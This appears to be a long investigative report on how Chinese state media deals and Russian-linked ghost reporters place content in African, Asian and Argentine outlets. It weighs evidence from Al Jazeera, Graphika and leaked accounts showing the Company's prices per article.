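The Jakarta Post, an English-language Indonesian daily, keeps its Chinese inserts separate from its own journalism. It reportedly agreed in 2016 to carry China Watch, China Daily's supplement, and since late 2023 it has printed a full page from the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, every Friday. Its editor-in-chief called the China Daily arrangement "purely commercial", according to Lingua Sinica. The editor said that China Daily buys advertising space, that the pages carry disclaimers, and that the two papers don't collaborate editorially. China's mission to ASEAN, the south-east Asian bloc, called the same inserts a new window for Indonesians to understand China.

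These inserts are sponsored content, since China Daily pays for the space. But the Jakarta Post also republishes articles by China Daily, Xinhua and Chinese ambassadors. The Jakarta Post and China Daily both belong to the Asia News Network, a regional content-sharing alliance. The same paper may therefore carry Chinese state material as a marked advertisement on one page and as an ordinary article on another.

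Other outlets hide the source. Han and Rakhmat found that Indonesian papers sometimes run translated Chinese state articles as their own, without clear labels. In Kenya, one of the KBC reporter's stories covered poverty reduction in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, without explicitly mentioning that it came from Chinese state media. The Media Council of Kenya, which promotes ethical standards, publicly rebuked KBC, and the broadcaster deleted some of the stories.

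The KBC articles came through a reporter's personal contacts, whereas the Brazilian agreement requires a credit on everything. If other agreements contain similar clauses, the formal deals may be the most transparent part of the system, and the local editor would be as responsible as Xinhua for a missing label.

### Bureaus, networks and opinion writers

Xinhua had 37 bureaus in Africa at the start of 2023, up from 30 in 2014 and more than any other news agency. Fu told his hosts in Lusaka that Xinhua was present in 48 countries south of the Sahara, but he may have been counting places without a full bureau. The expansion began in earnest after the 2008 financial crisis, when Western organisations were cutting their foreign coverage. The bureaus produce public news that partners can reprint, as well as confidential "internal reference" reports on sensitive subjects for Chinese officials.

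The Belt and Road News Network, named after China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad, brings partners together under one organisation. The People's Daily chairs it from Beijing, and when it started in 2019 it had members in 25 developing countries, including Nigeria, Ethiopia and Zambia. Newer groups have similar aims. In August 2025, Bangladesh's Daily Sun and Xinhua agreed to set up a Global South Media News Network, for which Xinhua would host the secretariat and organise workshops. At a July 2026 meeting of China Daily's alliance with South and Southeast Asian media, members signed over 20 agreements on joint production, tourism promotion and other projects, according to AAP's *Media join forces to shape shared narrative*, which presents China Daily's own account.

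Local opinion writers also publish the same messages under their own names. In *We Thought We Were Going to Learn About Journalism*, the Nigerian scholar Emeka Umejei tells Parete that African journalists, academics and columnists publish articles in major newspapers to spread Chinese positions. He says few people in Nigeria read China Daily, but readers find its arguments in This Day and Daily Trust without knowing where they came from. Columnists who admire China but take nothing from Beijing are not placing foreign content, though they are hard to tell apart from these writers.

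Umejei thinks China came to rely on partners because its own outlets had failed to win trust in Africa. People there asked why media that couldn't question China's leaders would question African leaders. Chinese propaganda officials call this approach "borrowing boats to reach the sea".

### The trips

China ran at least eight large training workshops for African media between 2004 and 2011. By 2011, more than 300 media officials from 48 countries had each spent about two weeks in China, taking courses with titles such as "The Taiwan Question". The trips soon spread beyond Africa. In a survey of journalists' unions by the International Federation of Journalists (2020), half of the unions said journalists from their countries had joined Chinese exchanges or training schemes.

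Umejei's book, *China in African Media*, is based on interviews with journalists in 14 African countries. Many who went on the trips told him they had expected to learn about journalism but got sightseeing and hospitality instead, or equipment that nobody taught them to use. They were often still glad to go. Umejei, who once went more than 15 months without pay at a Nigerian newspaper, says a journalist can save enough of the trip's allowance to buy a car or build a house.

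He says that after the participants return, they join a WhatsApp group where the Chinese embassy shares information and talking points. He says membership "works like a leash", because a journalist who criticises China risks missing the next trip. China also rotates the places, so somebody is always waiting for one. He adds that a few journalists drop out.

*Perception and practices* (2025) reports semi-structured interviews with 33 journalists in Nigeria, Ghana, Sierra Leone and Liberia. It divides the exchanges into short courses of one week to four months, a ten-month professional programme, and degree study of one to five years. The journalists' attitudes mixed optimism, pessimism and pragmatism, and the effects on their work differed between post-conflict societies and countries still moving towards democracy. Umejei, by contrast, told Parete that most African journalists who go become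 indebted to China and advocates for it. The interviews can't show whether most do, because the participants weren't chosen at random and there were only about eight per country.

Interviews also can't show that the trips changed anyone, because journalists who already like China are more likely to accept an invitation, and outlets that already follow its line are more likely to sign an agreement. ANTARA, for example, had published a special report repeating Beijing's account of the Xinjiang camps before its 2019 deal with Xinhua. The best evidence would come from comparing journalists' articles before and after a trip with those of colleagues who applied but didn't go.

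Some visiting journalists do repeat what their hosts told them. An editor at Kompas, a large Indonesian daily, visited Xinjiang in February 2019, praised China's fight against extremism and said he had seen no evidence of people being locked up. Han and Rakhmat found no sign that Indonesian media took up his view or that of another editor on the trip. After a different tour that August, a journalist from a regional paper, Radar Lombok, wrote that foreign media had spread false news about China.

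In the Chinese account, visiting journalists correct their own misconceptions. In *African journalists in China share misconceptions*, CGTN's Tang (2018) quotes Zipporah Wangaru Muthui, a Kenyan television producer attending a commerce ministry seminar in Beijing. She had thought China was a closed state whose journalists could report only good news, and was surprised to find stories about migrants and many other issues. She may well have been sincere, but an interview with a guest by her host's broadcaster is weak evidence of what most visitors thought.

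A Mauritian journalist gave a less flattering explanation for the trips' popularity, saying that colleagues "just go, take selfies, and return". If that is typical, many of the trips China pays for may change very little, though the journalists would still have a reason not to offend China.

### Influence, commerce or choice?

Umejei and Eisenman regard the whole system as an influence operation, and Chinese officials' statements partly support that view. Fu said in Lusaka that he wanted a favourable climate of public opinion for both countries' development. He also hoped the Zambezi FM deal would help both sides "better tell the stories of China-Zambia friendship", according to Lingua Sinica's *Xinhua Signs News Service Agreement with Zambezi FM Radio*. Such officials clearly want to change opinion, but they may not succeed. In Indonesia, trust in China remained low between 2019 and 2021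 despite the agreements.

The commercial explanation fits the Jakarta Post's inserts, which are paid for and carry a disclaimer, but it fits ANTARA's deals poorly because they came out of a state visit. AP's chief executive also called his agency's arrangement "purely commercial", yet he told senators that AP, like most major agencies, needed an agreement with Chinese state media to operate in China. The China Media Project rightly argues that this makes the arrangement political, but that doesn't mean Xinhua influences AP's reporting.

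Many African journalists think their critics apply a double standard. One told Umejei that training in China couldn't be unethical when African governments were borrowing money there for infrastructure. Hélio Doyle, EBC's president in 2023, wanted similar agreements with several countries for diversity and said "the final journalistic criteria are in our hands", according to Agência Brasil's *New Brazil–China deals bolster exchange between news outlets* (2023). That argument was credible for EBC because it also paid for Reuters, but it is much weaker for Zambia, where an official approved a deal without knowing what Xinhua was.

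Xinhua might still offset Western dominance of foreign news if it covered Africa differently from Western media. Kenyan journalists at Chinese outlets told Umejei that it doesn't, except when Chinese economic or political interests are involved, and then the coverage is very positive. He concludes that Africans are getting another outside power rather than an alternative to the old one. He also says that China is doing nothing different from the United States or Britain, but that Chinese dominance would be much worse because it might harm African democracy. These claims are compatible if he means that the countries use similar methods but have different kinds of government.

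### The same tests for everyone else

ANTARA has signed deals with several kinds of agency, which makes them easier to compare. It reported that in February 2025 it renewed a decades-old agreement with Turkey's state agency, Anadolu, covering text, photographs, video, technical help and coverage of state visits. The Indonesian Cabinet Secretariat's *Indonesia, Türkiye Ink Cooperation in Several Sectors* lists the agreement alongside a drone factory. ANTARA also has a 2023 cooperation deal with Italy's ANSA, which belongs to Italian newspaper publishers rather than the state. Speakers at that signing also talked about friendship between the two countries, so such diplomatic language is a poor guide to who controls the news.

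| Supplier | Who controls the copy | What it usually asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, China Media Group | The Chinese state and Communist Party | Often no money, but goodwill towards China |
| Anadolu, TASS, Gulf state agencies | Their governments | An exchange of material |
| AFP, the BBC, Deutsche Welle | Their own editors, though governments supply some or most of the money | A subscription or partnership |
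| Reuters, AP | Their own editors | A fee |
| Western donors | The newsroom they fund | Work on agreed subjects and accounts of the spending |

The suppliers differ most in editorial independence. Party officials make the editorial decisions in Chinese outlets' African offices, and one CGTN employee in Nairobi said that many of the important ones were made at a Wednesday meeting open only to party members. Russia's TASS and Gulf agencies such as the United Arab Emirates' WAM are also state-owned. In September 2025, TASS and Xinhua agreed to give each other access to their Chinese, Russian and English news feeds, according to TASS (2025).

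A 1957 French law bars any political, ideological or economic group from controlling AFP, although the state provides much of AFP's income. The BBC and Deutsche Welle have comparable legal protection. Such protection covers editing but not budgets, as the 2025 cuts to Voice of America showed. A Taipei Times (2025) commentary, written with Taiwan's interests in mind, warned that the American cuts would leave more room for Chinese views in Indonesia.

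Western agencies have a less impressive record on disclosure. In 2020 Reuters reported on declassified files showing that the British government had secretly funded the agency in the 1960s and 1970s and had used the BBC to hide the payments. When Fu met the heads of AP, Reuters and Britain's PA Media in June 2024, Xinhua covered the meetings enthusiastically, but the three companies published nothing about them. Every page of Reuters' contract with EBC is marked "confidential", and outsiders can read it only because it is in Brazil's public procurement records. Readers do at least see a Reuters or AFP credit on most stories.

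Western donors also set conditions. They choose which subjects to fund, but when they pay for reporting on health or elections, they normally leave the writing to the newsroom. The Solomon Star's pledge to promote China went much further.

China also gives foreign agencies less access than it seeks abroad. Under its rules, Chinese newsrooms can't subscribe to a foreign agency directly, and Xinhua selects what foreign agencies may release and deletes anything banned, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Measures for Administering the Release of News and Information in China*. African media companies can't operate in China as freely as Chinese ones do in Africa, although official documents describe the relationship as an exchange (Madrid-Morales and Wasserman, 2022). Some agreements let each side use the other's copy. CCTV+, a Chinese state video service, may use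 material from Peru's state news agency, according to Andina's *Editora Peru signs cooperation agreement with China's CCTV+* (2025), but Chinese editors decide whether anyone in China sees it.

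## How do invented authors get into real newspapers?

A reader can look up a Xinhua credit, but looking up Gregoire Cyrille Dongobada would not have helped. Dongobada, a supposed analyst whose work reached a Burkinabe newspaper through the Togolese journalist Aubin Koutele, had Facebook and X accounts with a photograph, as well as at least 75 articles in outlets from Senegal to Cameroon. An editor who spent two minutes checking him would probably have been reassured.

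### The referee's photograph

The man in the photograph was Jean Claude Sendeoli, a secondary-school teacher and football referee in Bangui. Hundreds of people went to his funeral in September 2020, and FIFA listed him in its obituaries. Dongobada's first article appeared the following February. According to Ritzen, someone had taken a 2017 picture from Sendeoli's Facebook page and mirrored it. Ritzen's team at Al Jazeera could find no trace of Dongobada before that article. Dongobada wrote as a military expert, but the team found no university, think tank or research paper connected with him, and nobody at the outlets they contacted had ever spoken to him.

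Almost all his articles argued that French influence harms Africa and that Russian soldiers help it. One headline was "France's jealousy of the successes of the Russian presence in Mali".

Al Jazeera identified more than 15 such writers and at least 200 articles, in more than a dozen countries, since early 2021. Roughly a third of the articles carry Dongobada's byline. Most of the other writers called themselves freelance journalists, and many had no social media profile, which suggests that whoever built Dongobada's profiles did more than most editors required. Koutele supplied only some of the bylines, so the operation presumably had other ways of reaching editors.

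### From a Word file to a name

Koutele sent the articles as Word documents, which store details about the computer and the user that produced them. These details included some Cyrillic text in every document. One document also had a ten-digit number beginning with 7, Russia's country code, in the field for the person who last saved it. Al Jazeera's reporters ran the number through apps that match phone numbers to names, and got the name Seth Boampong Wiredu.

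Wiredu moved from Ghana to Russia in 2008 to study and had become a Russian citizen by 2019. CNN reported in 2020 that he had hired people in Ghana and Nigeria to post inflammatory messages before that year's American election. They were working for the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll factory" that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. Wiredu denied any involvement with the agency. In 2021 he acted in *Tourist*, a film funded by Prigozhin's Wagner Group about Russian fighters in the Central African Republic.

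| Clue | What it supports | Why it isn't conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| The articles praise Russia and attack France or the UN | Someone wanted to spread a pro-Russian message | Many people in former French colonies sincerely hold these views |
| Cyrillic in every file | The files passed through a computer set up in a language such as Russian | Bulgarian, Serbian and Ukrainian also use Cyrillic |
| The phone number in one file | A man with a record of similar work may have handled it | Al Jazeera says it "does not directly prove involvement" |
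| Forwarded messages and talk of a "client" | Koutele was acting for someone else | Neither identifies the client |

The Cyrillic is the strongest of these clues, because it appears in every file and has no obvious innocent explanation in articles supposedly written by French-speaking Africans. Someone could have planted it to incriminate Russia, but it went unnoticed for three years, and a forger would probably have wanted people to find it sooner. The phone number is more striking but is weaker evidence, because it comes from a single document and an app can match a number to the wrong person.

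Together the clues make Russian involvement likely, and the experts Al Jazeera consulted thought so too. *Africa's Ghost Reporters* (2025), from the American University in Bulgaria, goes further and traces the operation "all the way to Wagner". That link depends on Wiredu, whose known connection to Wagner is a part in a film, and on his old employer having had the same founder as Wagner. The case for Russian involvement has since become stronger, partly because leaked documents that Forbidden Stories examined show that the Company, Russia's influence network, budgeted for paid articles in 2024. The documents don't show who was paying Koutele in 2022.

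Koutele says his website made no agreement on behalf of Russia-linked clients and that he didn't know a pro-Russian campaign existed. He may well not have known about the campaign. He also says he was helping colleagues get published, which is harder to believe because he told the Burkinabe editor that a client had agreed the price.

### Forty-four personas

In an August 2026 study, Graphika and Code for Africa looked for invented bylines on a larger scale. They started with websites that journalists and researchers, including Al Jazeera and France 24, had already found publishing stories by ghost reporters. They then searched for more sites with the same kind of material and used text-based detection to find bylines that nobody had reported.

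The 44 ghost reporters and fake experts they found were active between 2021 and 2026. Their articles and quotations appeared at 658 web addresses. The 138 websites carried them, and so did 113 Facebook accounts or pages. The 658 include social media posts, so the total isn't comparable with Al Jazeera's 200 articles. Some of the Facebook accounts belonged to ordinary users, others to coordinated fake networks or official Russian bodies. Meta, which owns Facebook, supported the project, which may be why the main findings give a figure for Facebook but none for X or Telegram.

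The network clustered around 15 ghost reporters and 24 websites, so a few sympathetic or careless outlets may have done much of the publishing. The method could also account for some of this clustering, since researchers who search outwards from known sites will mostly find others closely connected to them. For the same reason, the count of 44 is a minimum. The study also left out the Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese bylines that other researchers have attributed to Russia.

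Graphika has only medium confidence that six of the personas are fabricated, because they share names with real experts. The researchers found no sign that these experts had promoted the articles and couldn't otherwise connect them to the work. Someone may have borrowed the experts' names, or an expert may have written an article and never mentioned it. The caution seems fair to me, because a mistake would mean labelling a living academic a Russian fabrication.

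Checking the author of an article gives no protection against the fake experts, because the reporter who quotes them may be genuine.

Some of the 44 invented journalists in Graphika's count came from Storm-1516, a Russia-aligned operation that plants false stories about corruption in Ukraine and the West. They posed as African and West Asian journalists and published through outlets in those regions, but their stories weren't aimed at African readers. The operation presumably used these outlets because a story that has already appeared in a newspaper is easier to spread elsewhere.

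### Yi Fan, Anita Pettit and others

Other states besides Russia take on personas, though Russia may do so more often. Disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz went further, telling Al Jazeera that the practice sets Russia apart from other states.

Articles by Yi Fan described the author first as an analyst at China's foreign ministry, then as a journalist and finally as an independent analyst, according to Fortune (2024). The US State Department exposed the byline in September 2023, in a Global Engagement Center (2023) report on how China tries to reshape the world's information. The placement became covert when the articles stopped mentioning the foreign ministry, because readers could no longer tell roughly whose opinion they were reading.

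China's foreign ministry called the American report disinformation and the United States an "empire of lies", according to the China Media Project (2023). The report deserves some caution because it comes from a rival government. Still, it's hard to think of a good reason for a writer's job description to keep moving further from the state. Kenya's CapitalFM, which had run Yi Fan's opinion pieces, later published one by another invented commentator, the supposed Russian analyst Manuel Godsin, according to Vanguard.

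Anita Pettit, supposedly a French-Ghanaian investigative journalist who had studied near Paris, was an invented persona whose articles ran in African outlets such as La Revue de l'Afrique and Net Afrique. Daily Maverick's *Age of Disinformation* attributes her to Percepto International, an Israeli private intelligence company. Percepto's chief executive, Royi Burstien, described her to reporters from Story Killers, an investigation by 30 newsrooms, who were posing as clients and secretly recording him. He said Percepto had used the persona since 2019, on one project in France and two in Africa, and he offered the reporters her services.

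Percepto invented a past for her on a personal blog, with posts about a trip to Ghana, her missing mother and a hostel called the Sleepy Hippo. The travel pictures were stock images, cropped and reversed so that an image search wouldn't find the originals. Her portraits combined the bodies of two models with the face of a Jamaican-born engineer. Most of the reporting on her website was copied word for word from French newspapers, including Le Monde.

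Percepto answered "No" when the journalists asked whether it had created her. Burstien was making a sales pitch and had good reason to exaggerate what she had achieved, but anyone can check the stolen photographs. His recorded offer is stronger evidence of who controlled a persona than anything in Koutele's Word files. Nobody has identified the clients. If they were politicians in the countries where she published, her case falls outside foreign content placement, even though a foreign company ran her.

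Burstien also claimed credit for an article that didn't need an invented reporter. In 2020 Valeurs Actuelles, a French far-right magazine, ran an opinion piece asking whether the International Committee of the Red Cross was unintentionally helping terrorists in Burkina Faso. Burstien said Percepto had obtained the intelligence behind it for a government client and had taken it to the French press because it wouldn't resonate in local media. The French side spent over a month validating the material. Burkinabe news sites then circulated the article, and the Red Cross feared for its staff's safety. Percepto later called the account untrue. If Burstien's version is right, a month of checking didn't prevent publication, probably because the checks covered the information and not the people who wanted it published.

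According to Eastern Eye, AFP found hundreds of articles in 2023 that praised Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh before an election. The bylines belonged to supposedly independent experts with doubtful credentials and fake photographs, and nobody knew who was behind the articles. Leading Asian media published them, as did Xinhua, which can easily afford to check its authors. Wire agencies can also spread quotes from fake experts. Machado and Alaphilippe (2023), of the research group EU DisinfoLab, found that the Indian agency ANI had repeatedly quoted non-existent experts, journalists and think tanks that attacked Pakistan and China.

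### Why editors missed them

The editor in Burkina Faso treated the missing byline as a detail to fill in, and got a name from a single WhatsApp message. DAIDAC attributes such limited checking to scarce resources and notes that most of the exchanges took place on WhatsApp, where two people can settle everything in a few lines without hearing from the author.

Philip Obaji, a journalist who worked on the Al Jazeera investigation, was shocked that outlets had taken money without checking either the authors or the people who brought the articles. He believes a check would have exposed both. He is probably right about the authors but too optimistic about the middlemen. Koutele, one of the middlemen, really was a journalist and ran a news site, TogoMedia24, so an editor who looked him up would have found that he was what he claimed to be. He told Al Jazeera that journalists across Africa help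 one another. Editors with no money for correspondents depend on that help, and the operation worked because their trust in it is usually justified.

An editor who copies an article from another site has no sender to question and may assume that the first outlet knew the author. In Dongobada's case, none of the outlets Al Jazeera reached knew the author.

The articles were also hard to fault on their facts. An essay on why West Africans resent France, for example, contains little a fact-checker could disprove, and Jankowicz thinks many Africans would agree with it. An editor checking such a piece for accuracy could reasonably have approved it.

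Thin staffing makes this worse. Sbu Ngalwa of The African Editors Forum describes newsrooms as smaller, "hollowed-out and high-pressure", but he doesn't accept that as a reason to skip the checks.

Some publishers have used invented authors themselves. In September 2022 Code for Africa reported that South Africa's Independent Media, which owns the Sunday Independent, had used a fake journalist called Jamie Roz, as Vanguard recounts. The articles appeared 75 times across the group's titles, as part of an effort to draw attention away from the troubles of its parent company, whose accounts several banks had closed. The group later became the main outlet for Godsin, and its record makes it harder to believe that it was simply fooled.

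### Older than ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. By then Percepto had been running Pettit for about three years, Dongobada had been publishing for nearly two, and Code for Africa had already exposed Jamie Roz. Burstien said his company had been operating false identities since 2013 or 2014.

*AI and Africa's 'counterfeit' journalists*, published in April 2025 by the Institute for Security Studies, a South African think tank, discusses both Pettit and the ghost reporters as part of a trend of AI-driven impersonation. That label fits them badly because, although software clearly altered Pettit's portraits, the articles on her website were plagiarized, and Koutele offered the Burkinabe paper its first Dongobada article nine months before ChatGPT came out. The institute recommends teaching newsrooms about AI, which might help with later cases but would not have caught either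 of these.

Jankowicz was surprised that Dongobada's creators had used a dead man's face instead of generating one with artificial intelligence. Free websites could already produce realistic faces of people who had never lived, and one of those would have been safer because nobody could have traced it to a funeral in Bangui.

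## What do leaked accounts show about prices and scale?

Nobody outside the operation knows how much Aubin Koutele's client sent him for Dongobada's article. Leaked accounts from the Company, the Russian influence network, give a rare view of the client's side. They date mostly from 2024, two years after Koutele's deal, and record what staff told their superiors they were paying.

An anonymous source sent 76 internal documents, totaling 1,431 pages in Russian, to the editor-in-chief of The Continent, a pan-African newspaper. The Continent shared them with a consortium that included Forbidden Stories, openDemocracy, the Russian outlets IStories and the Dossier Center, and All Eyes On Wagner, a research project that tracks the Wagner Group. The consortium began publishing on 14 February 2026. The documents include country strategies, staff biographies, campaign reports and about 200 pages of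 expenses.

### Are the papers genuine?

The journalists compared the papers with earlier investigations and public records, and consulted European security sources. They also showed the papers to Ivan Klyszcz, who studies Russia's role in Africa at the International Centre for Defence and Security. All Eyes On Wagner's *A new chef in the kitchen* (2026) reports that he found the language natural for internal Russian communications and had seen similar tables in Russian government files. A rent invoice for January 2024 gives a St Petersburg address that the US Treasury had already linked to Africa Politology, Wagner's influence arm.

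The leaked accounts show nearly a dozen South African influencers earning an average of $150 for each post on X attacking the Democratic Alliance, an opposition party. One of them, Ntate Williams, confirmed the rate to Forbidden Stories. A careful forger could have copied the address and imitated the tables, but it would have been much harder to fake prices that strangers later confirmed.

A second leak makes forgery very unlikely. According to All Eyes On Wagner's *Breached* (2026), the Company's security staff wrote a memo on 24 March 2026 that refers to The Continent's documents and blames the intelligence services of Ukraine, France or the United States for the leak. Staff then planned to split up departments, restrict access to data and finish moving to a new office, which they would be unlikely to do if the documents were fake. The memo isn't fully independent confirmation, because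 All Eyes On Wagner obtained and verified it too. If the security staff guessed right about the source, an intelligence service may have chosen which pages to release, which could distort the picture even if every page is genuine.

### What the budget covered

Peruchon and Layan give the January to October 2024 budget as 7.3 million euros in one place and nearly $7.3 million in another. The underlying sum is about 660 million roubles, which IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) converts to roughly $8.6 million.

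The differences come from exchange rates. The IStories figure implies about 77 roubles to the dollar, roughly the rate when the articles came out in 2026. The money was spent in 2024, when a dollar cost about 90 roubles, so the right figure for 660 million roubles is $7.3 million. The euro figure is close to what the same roubles would have been worth in early 2026, so its match with the dollar figure is probably a coincidence.

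*Ghost Journalists, Cash and Kremlin Scripts* (Álvarez Jurado, 2026) reports that roughly two-thirds of the $7.3 million went to what the Company called "political science", which included lobbying, opinion polls and paid informants. The rest, about $2.4 million or $240,000 a month, went to media placements. Peruchon and Layan found that monthly spending on articles often exceeded $300,000. That fits the average if spending was lower in the earlier months, and the Argentine articles did begin only in June. Africa Confidential's *How Moscow wages social media war* (2026) treats the whole $7.3 million as spending on influencers and journalists, which overstates that spending about threefold.

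Bank records can't show how much of this money reached anyone. All Eyes On Wagner's *Anatomy of deception* (2026) reports that staff received more than 90 million roubles (about $1 million) in cash in July 2024 alone. JSC Inter, the small St Petersburg firm that All Eyes On Wagner believes Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service used to fund the Company, declared a turnover of 6.7 million roubles for the whole year, around 1% of the ten-month budget. The main evidence of payment is therefore a set of spreadsheets filled in by the organisation that handed out the cash.

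### How staff recorded a placement

Most of the articles that journalists have traced were bought under Project Magadan, the Company's code name for an anti-Western campaign that began under Prigozhin. The Company's media staff listed the articles, videos and social media posts they had bought each month, with the price of each. In August 2024 they listed 516 items totalling $340,000, an average of about $660 each.

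For Argentina they also recorded the outlet and a link to each article, but not whom they had contacted, how, or who had taken the money. Anyone can check that an article ran, but the price beside it is much harder to check.

Prices varied a good deal by market. Pham (2026), who examined the Ivorian campaign for France 24, calculated an average price from the Company's totals. The Argentine average is the reported total divided by the number of articles.

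| Market | Price per article in the accounts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| French-speaking West Africa | $250 to $700 | Peruchon and Layan |
| Benin | Up to $600 | Peruchon and Layan |
| Ivory Coast campaign | $631 on average | Pham |
| African outlets covering a rally in Bangui | $220 to $800 | IStories |
| Argentina | About $1,120 on average, up to $3,100 | Álvarez Jurado |
| An article on Libya | $10,000 | Peruchon and Layan |

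The Libyan price is the highest reported, but it was for a single article that may not have appeared in a Libyan outlet, so it is weak evidence of what Libyan newspapers charge.

The West African prices apply to far more articles. Euromaidan Press' *Russia listed Ivory Coast as a “promising country” for influence operations*, which summarises France 24's work, reports nearly 650 articles in 35 French-language outlets between June and October 2024. Peruchon and Layan count more than 700 in West African outlets over the same months, probably because they didn't limit their count to French-language outlets. At $250 to $700 each, 650 articles would have cost about $160,000 to $455,000.

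Many of the individual prices are suspiciously regular. Africa Confidential found a price of $700 for both an article criticising mine clearance in Angola and a Nigerian one accusing an NGO of supporting Tuareg separatists. An article about a Ukrainian-made drone in Burkina Faso and one in Ivory Coast questioning a malaria vaccine programme cost $500 each. Outlets in countries with such different advertising markets would be unlikely to quote identical fees, so somebody in the chain, perhaps a middleman or a member of staff, was probably working from a price list.

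### Ivory Coast

Between May and October 2024, according to the accounts, the Company placed 49 articles aimed at Ivorians in 22 outlets, plus 14 articles about other African countries in one Ivorian outlet. It put the cost of all 63 at $39,800.

Ukraine's embassy in Abidjan, which had opened that April, was a main target. On 12 July the Ghanaian site GhanaWeb published an article saying that posters in Abidjan were offering Ivorians $3,000 and European residency to fight for Ukraine. The embassy says it had nothing to do with any posters. Neither the embassy nor Mohamed Kebe, an Ivorian fact-checker, saw one on the street, although the Company's reports describe putting them up.

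GhanaWeb had run the article in a section for promotional content and outside contributors, with a notice that its own journalists hadn't written it. The site charges $250 for that space, but the Company recorded $700. GhanaWeb didn't answer Pham's questions, and the other $450 could have gone to a writer, a middleman, a staff member or, less plausibly, GhanaWeb itself.

The gap was wider at a well-known Ivorian outlet that published 18 of the articles. The Company recorded $10,200 for them, about $567 each. The journalist who published them told Pham, on condition of anonymity, that he had received nothing and hadn't known that a Russian intelligence service was behind them. A man who supplies content to the paper provided the articles, which ran under the label "special correspondents", used for unpaid outside contributors. The journalist turned some down because he couldn't verify them.

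He has an obvious reason to deny taking Russian money, but his explanation fits how some Ivorian papers work. Marc-André Boisvert, an analyst at Cronos Europe, told Pham that certain papers exist to promote one politician and will take almost anything to fill the remaining pages. Such a paper doesn't need a bribe to run a supplied article. If the supplier charged the Company $567 for an article he then gave away, the editor, the supplier and the Company's staff could all have been satisfied, and only the people funding the Company would have lost money.

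### Argentina

Argentina was one of the most expensive markets among the at least 15 countries the journalists reviewed. Between June and October 2024, the Company recorded about $280,000 for roughly 250 articles in over 20 outlets. The articles argued against military support for Ukraine, attacked President Javier Milei, and tried to stir up trouble between Argentina and Chile.

Álvarez Jurado gives totals for four outlets, from which the average prices follow.

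| Outlet | Articles | Total recorded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realpolitik | 20 | $10,600 | $530 |
| Diario Registrado | 26 | $28,600 | $1,100 |
| C5N | 17 | $32,900 | $1,935 |
| Ámbito | 8 | $20,000 | $2,500 |

Ámbito's average price is nearly five times Realpolitik's. A larger or better-known outlet can reasonably charge more, so this gap alone doesn't suggest fraud. But three of the four averages are round numbers, and nine of Diario Registrado's articles, all under one byline, also average exactly $1,100, which again looks like a fixed rate per outlet. The outlets may have set these rates themselves, but nobody at Diario Registrado, C5N or Ámbito replied to requests for comment.

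Some of the authors didn't exist. "Gabriel di Taranto" wrote 19 articles, which the Company recorded at $29,900. He claimed a master's degree in political communication from the Universidad Nacional de Avellaneda, but the university told Forbidden Stories that it offers no such course and has no record of him. The photo of "Juan Carlos López" came from a stock photo library, and the photo of "Marcelo Lopreiatto" also appears in an article about free AI-generated portraits. The three bylines account for 40 articles and $56,200. Manuel Godsin, the made-up analyst, appeared in Realpolitik.

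The best evidence that a paid campaign took place in Argentina is the 40 articles by people who don't exist, published in the outlets where the Company said it had placed them. Many Argentine journalists were writing against Milei in 2024 without any help from Russia, and a dishonest employee could have listed their columns as his own work. Articles by invented authors are harder to explain that way.

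El Destape published a fabricated story, under the name Fernanda Velázquez, that Milei had sent a "sabotage team" to attack Chile's Trans-Andean gas pipeline. The Company recorded $2,500 for it and called it "a fake story" in its own files. El Destape declined to comment. The article is no longer on its site, but archived copies survive.

### What the Argentine outlets said

The journalists contacted every Argentine outlet on the list and interviewed people at 15 of them. All 15 denied taking money from Russians or hearing from the Company. Most said they didn't know the articles' authors, and several said the pieces had come through intermediaries, whom they didn't name.

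Two sources admitted taking money from somebody else. Both said that the articles came from "businesspeople" who were worried about the economy or angry that Milei had suspended public works, and that the payments were far lower than the Company's figures. Forbidden Stories couldn't identify the businesspeople.

Others were surprised by the sums. Argentine journalists typically earn less than $700 a month, and interviewees said that even an established outlet very rarely gets that much for an article. Santiago Sautel, who runs Realpolitik, said the site regularly publishes opinion columns and that he knew of no scheme behind them. An employee of El Grito del Sur, presumably joking, said its editorial committee "eagerly hopes that Putin's Russian troops will advance to take London".

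The denials are weak evidence by themselves, because outlets that had sold articles to a foreign intelligence service would probably deny it. The two admissions are stronger evidence because they were embarrassing to make. They also suggest how most of the denials could be honest. A local middleman who said he represented unhappy businesspeople could easily have placed an attack on Milei without editors ever meeting a Russian. Martín Becerra, an Argentine media scholar, thought it "very unlikely" that no editor had noticed roughly 250 articles. Somebody probably did notice them, but that person needn't have known who was paying.

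### How much of the money arrived?

In only a few cases can outsiders compare the Company's prices with what people at the other end received.

| Case | Recorded by the Company | Account from the other end |
|---|---|---|
| GhanaWeb, one article | $700 | The site charges $250 for the space |
| Ivorian outlet, 18 articles | $10,200 | The journalist says he got nothing |
| Two Argentine sources | Up to $3,100 an article across the country | "Far lower" payments, from other parties |
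| South African influencers | About $150 a post | One influencer confirms the rate |

The comparison with Chad is looser. Journalists there admitted taking fees that come to about $80 to $330 an article, while the Company's usual price in West Africa was $250 to $700.

The influencer is the only case where the payer's and the recipient's figures match. Perhaps there was less room for anyone to take a cut because he was selling his own posts, while placing an article usually took more people.

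Some of the difference could therefore be legitimate costs. Someone had to write each article, translate it if necessary and find an editor, and Ephrem Yalike, who did this work in Bangui, earned far more from the Russians than the journalists he recruited. If GhanaWeb's ratio held for the Company's entire media budget, outlets would have received around $870,000 of the $2.4 million, but this is a guess based on one article. Investigators could improve it by asking every site on the list that sells space for its 2024 prices. One such site, Pulse Live Kenya, told the journalists that the Company's articles were commercial posts labelled as paid, and that it often can't see who funds a client's agency.

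An older leak supports the general level of the Company's prices. Africa Confidential's *Wagner pays cash for digital influence* (2023) used documents from a disgruntled former Wagner employee to describe payments to West African bloggers and broadcasters, usually $200 or $300 and sometimes $500 or more for a bigger platform. But those documents came from the same organisation's earlier bookkeeping, so if its staff were already padding their expenses in 2023, both leaks would contain the same error.

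### Why staff might exaggerate

The people who wrote the documents were reporting to their funders. Peruchon and Layan found that they praised their own exploits, left out failures and took credit for other organisations' achievements. Colleagues wrote an admiring biography of the network's head, Sergei Mashkevich.

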